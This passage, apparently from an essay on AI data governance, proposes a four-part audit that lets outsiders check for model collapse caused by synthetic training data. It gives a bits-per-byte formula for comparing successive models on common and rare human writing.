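This is close to the measurement an auditor of collapse needs, but it is an average and covers only code. Mowshowitz also notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted the comparison. If OpenAI repeated the measurement on rare human writing, it would give outsiders far more information about collapse and competitors little beyond the existing figures.

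### The smallest useful package

An auditor could test for collapse without taking any training data out of the developer's control. The necessary access has four parts:

1. **A table of the data mixture.** For each training stage, the developer states the share of synthetic text, the models that wrote it and the amount of human text kept from earlier generations. The auditor can publish the shares as ranges.
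2. **A random sample in a secure room.** The auditor draws 3,000 documents, with longer ones proportionally more likely to appear, and checks them against the table. If 10 percent are synthetic, the margin of error from sampling is about 1.1 percentage points, apart from any errors in recognising AI text. The developer should publish a hash of the whole dataset beforehand so that it can't prepare a cleaner version for the audit.
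3. **Scores on rare human text.** The auditor brings unpublished writing in two groups, common and rare, and the developer runs it through the base models of two successive generations. Only the totals for each group leave the building.
4. **Matched small models.** The developer trains models with and without the synthetic text, using random seeds chosen by the auditor, and reports how well each predicts the rare text.

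For the third part, the change in group $g$ is

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{B_g}\sum_{x \in g}\left[\log_2 p_{\text{old}}(x) - \log_2 p_{\text{new}}(x)\right],$$

where $B_g$ is the length of the group's text in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair if the two models have different tokenizers. A positive value means that the newer model predicts the text worse. If the loss on common text falls from 0.60 to 0.55 bits per byte while the loss on rare text rises from 1.10 to 1.15, the two changes are −0.05 and +0.05. Early collapse should produce this pattern, although filtering could produce it too.

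The auditor should use new texts each time, because a developer could train on texts it has already seen. Computing the same scores for the finished models would show how much post-training adds to any loss.

The last part takes the most compute, roughly 10,000 GPU-hours for the 32 small models in the earlier example. A developer might agree only to the first three parts. The auditor could then report how much synthetic text went into the model and whether the model had become worse at rare human writing, but not whether the synthetic text caused the decline.
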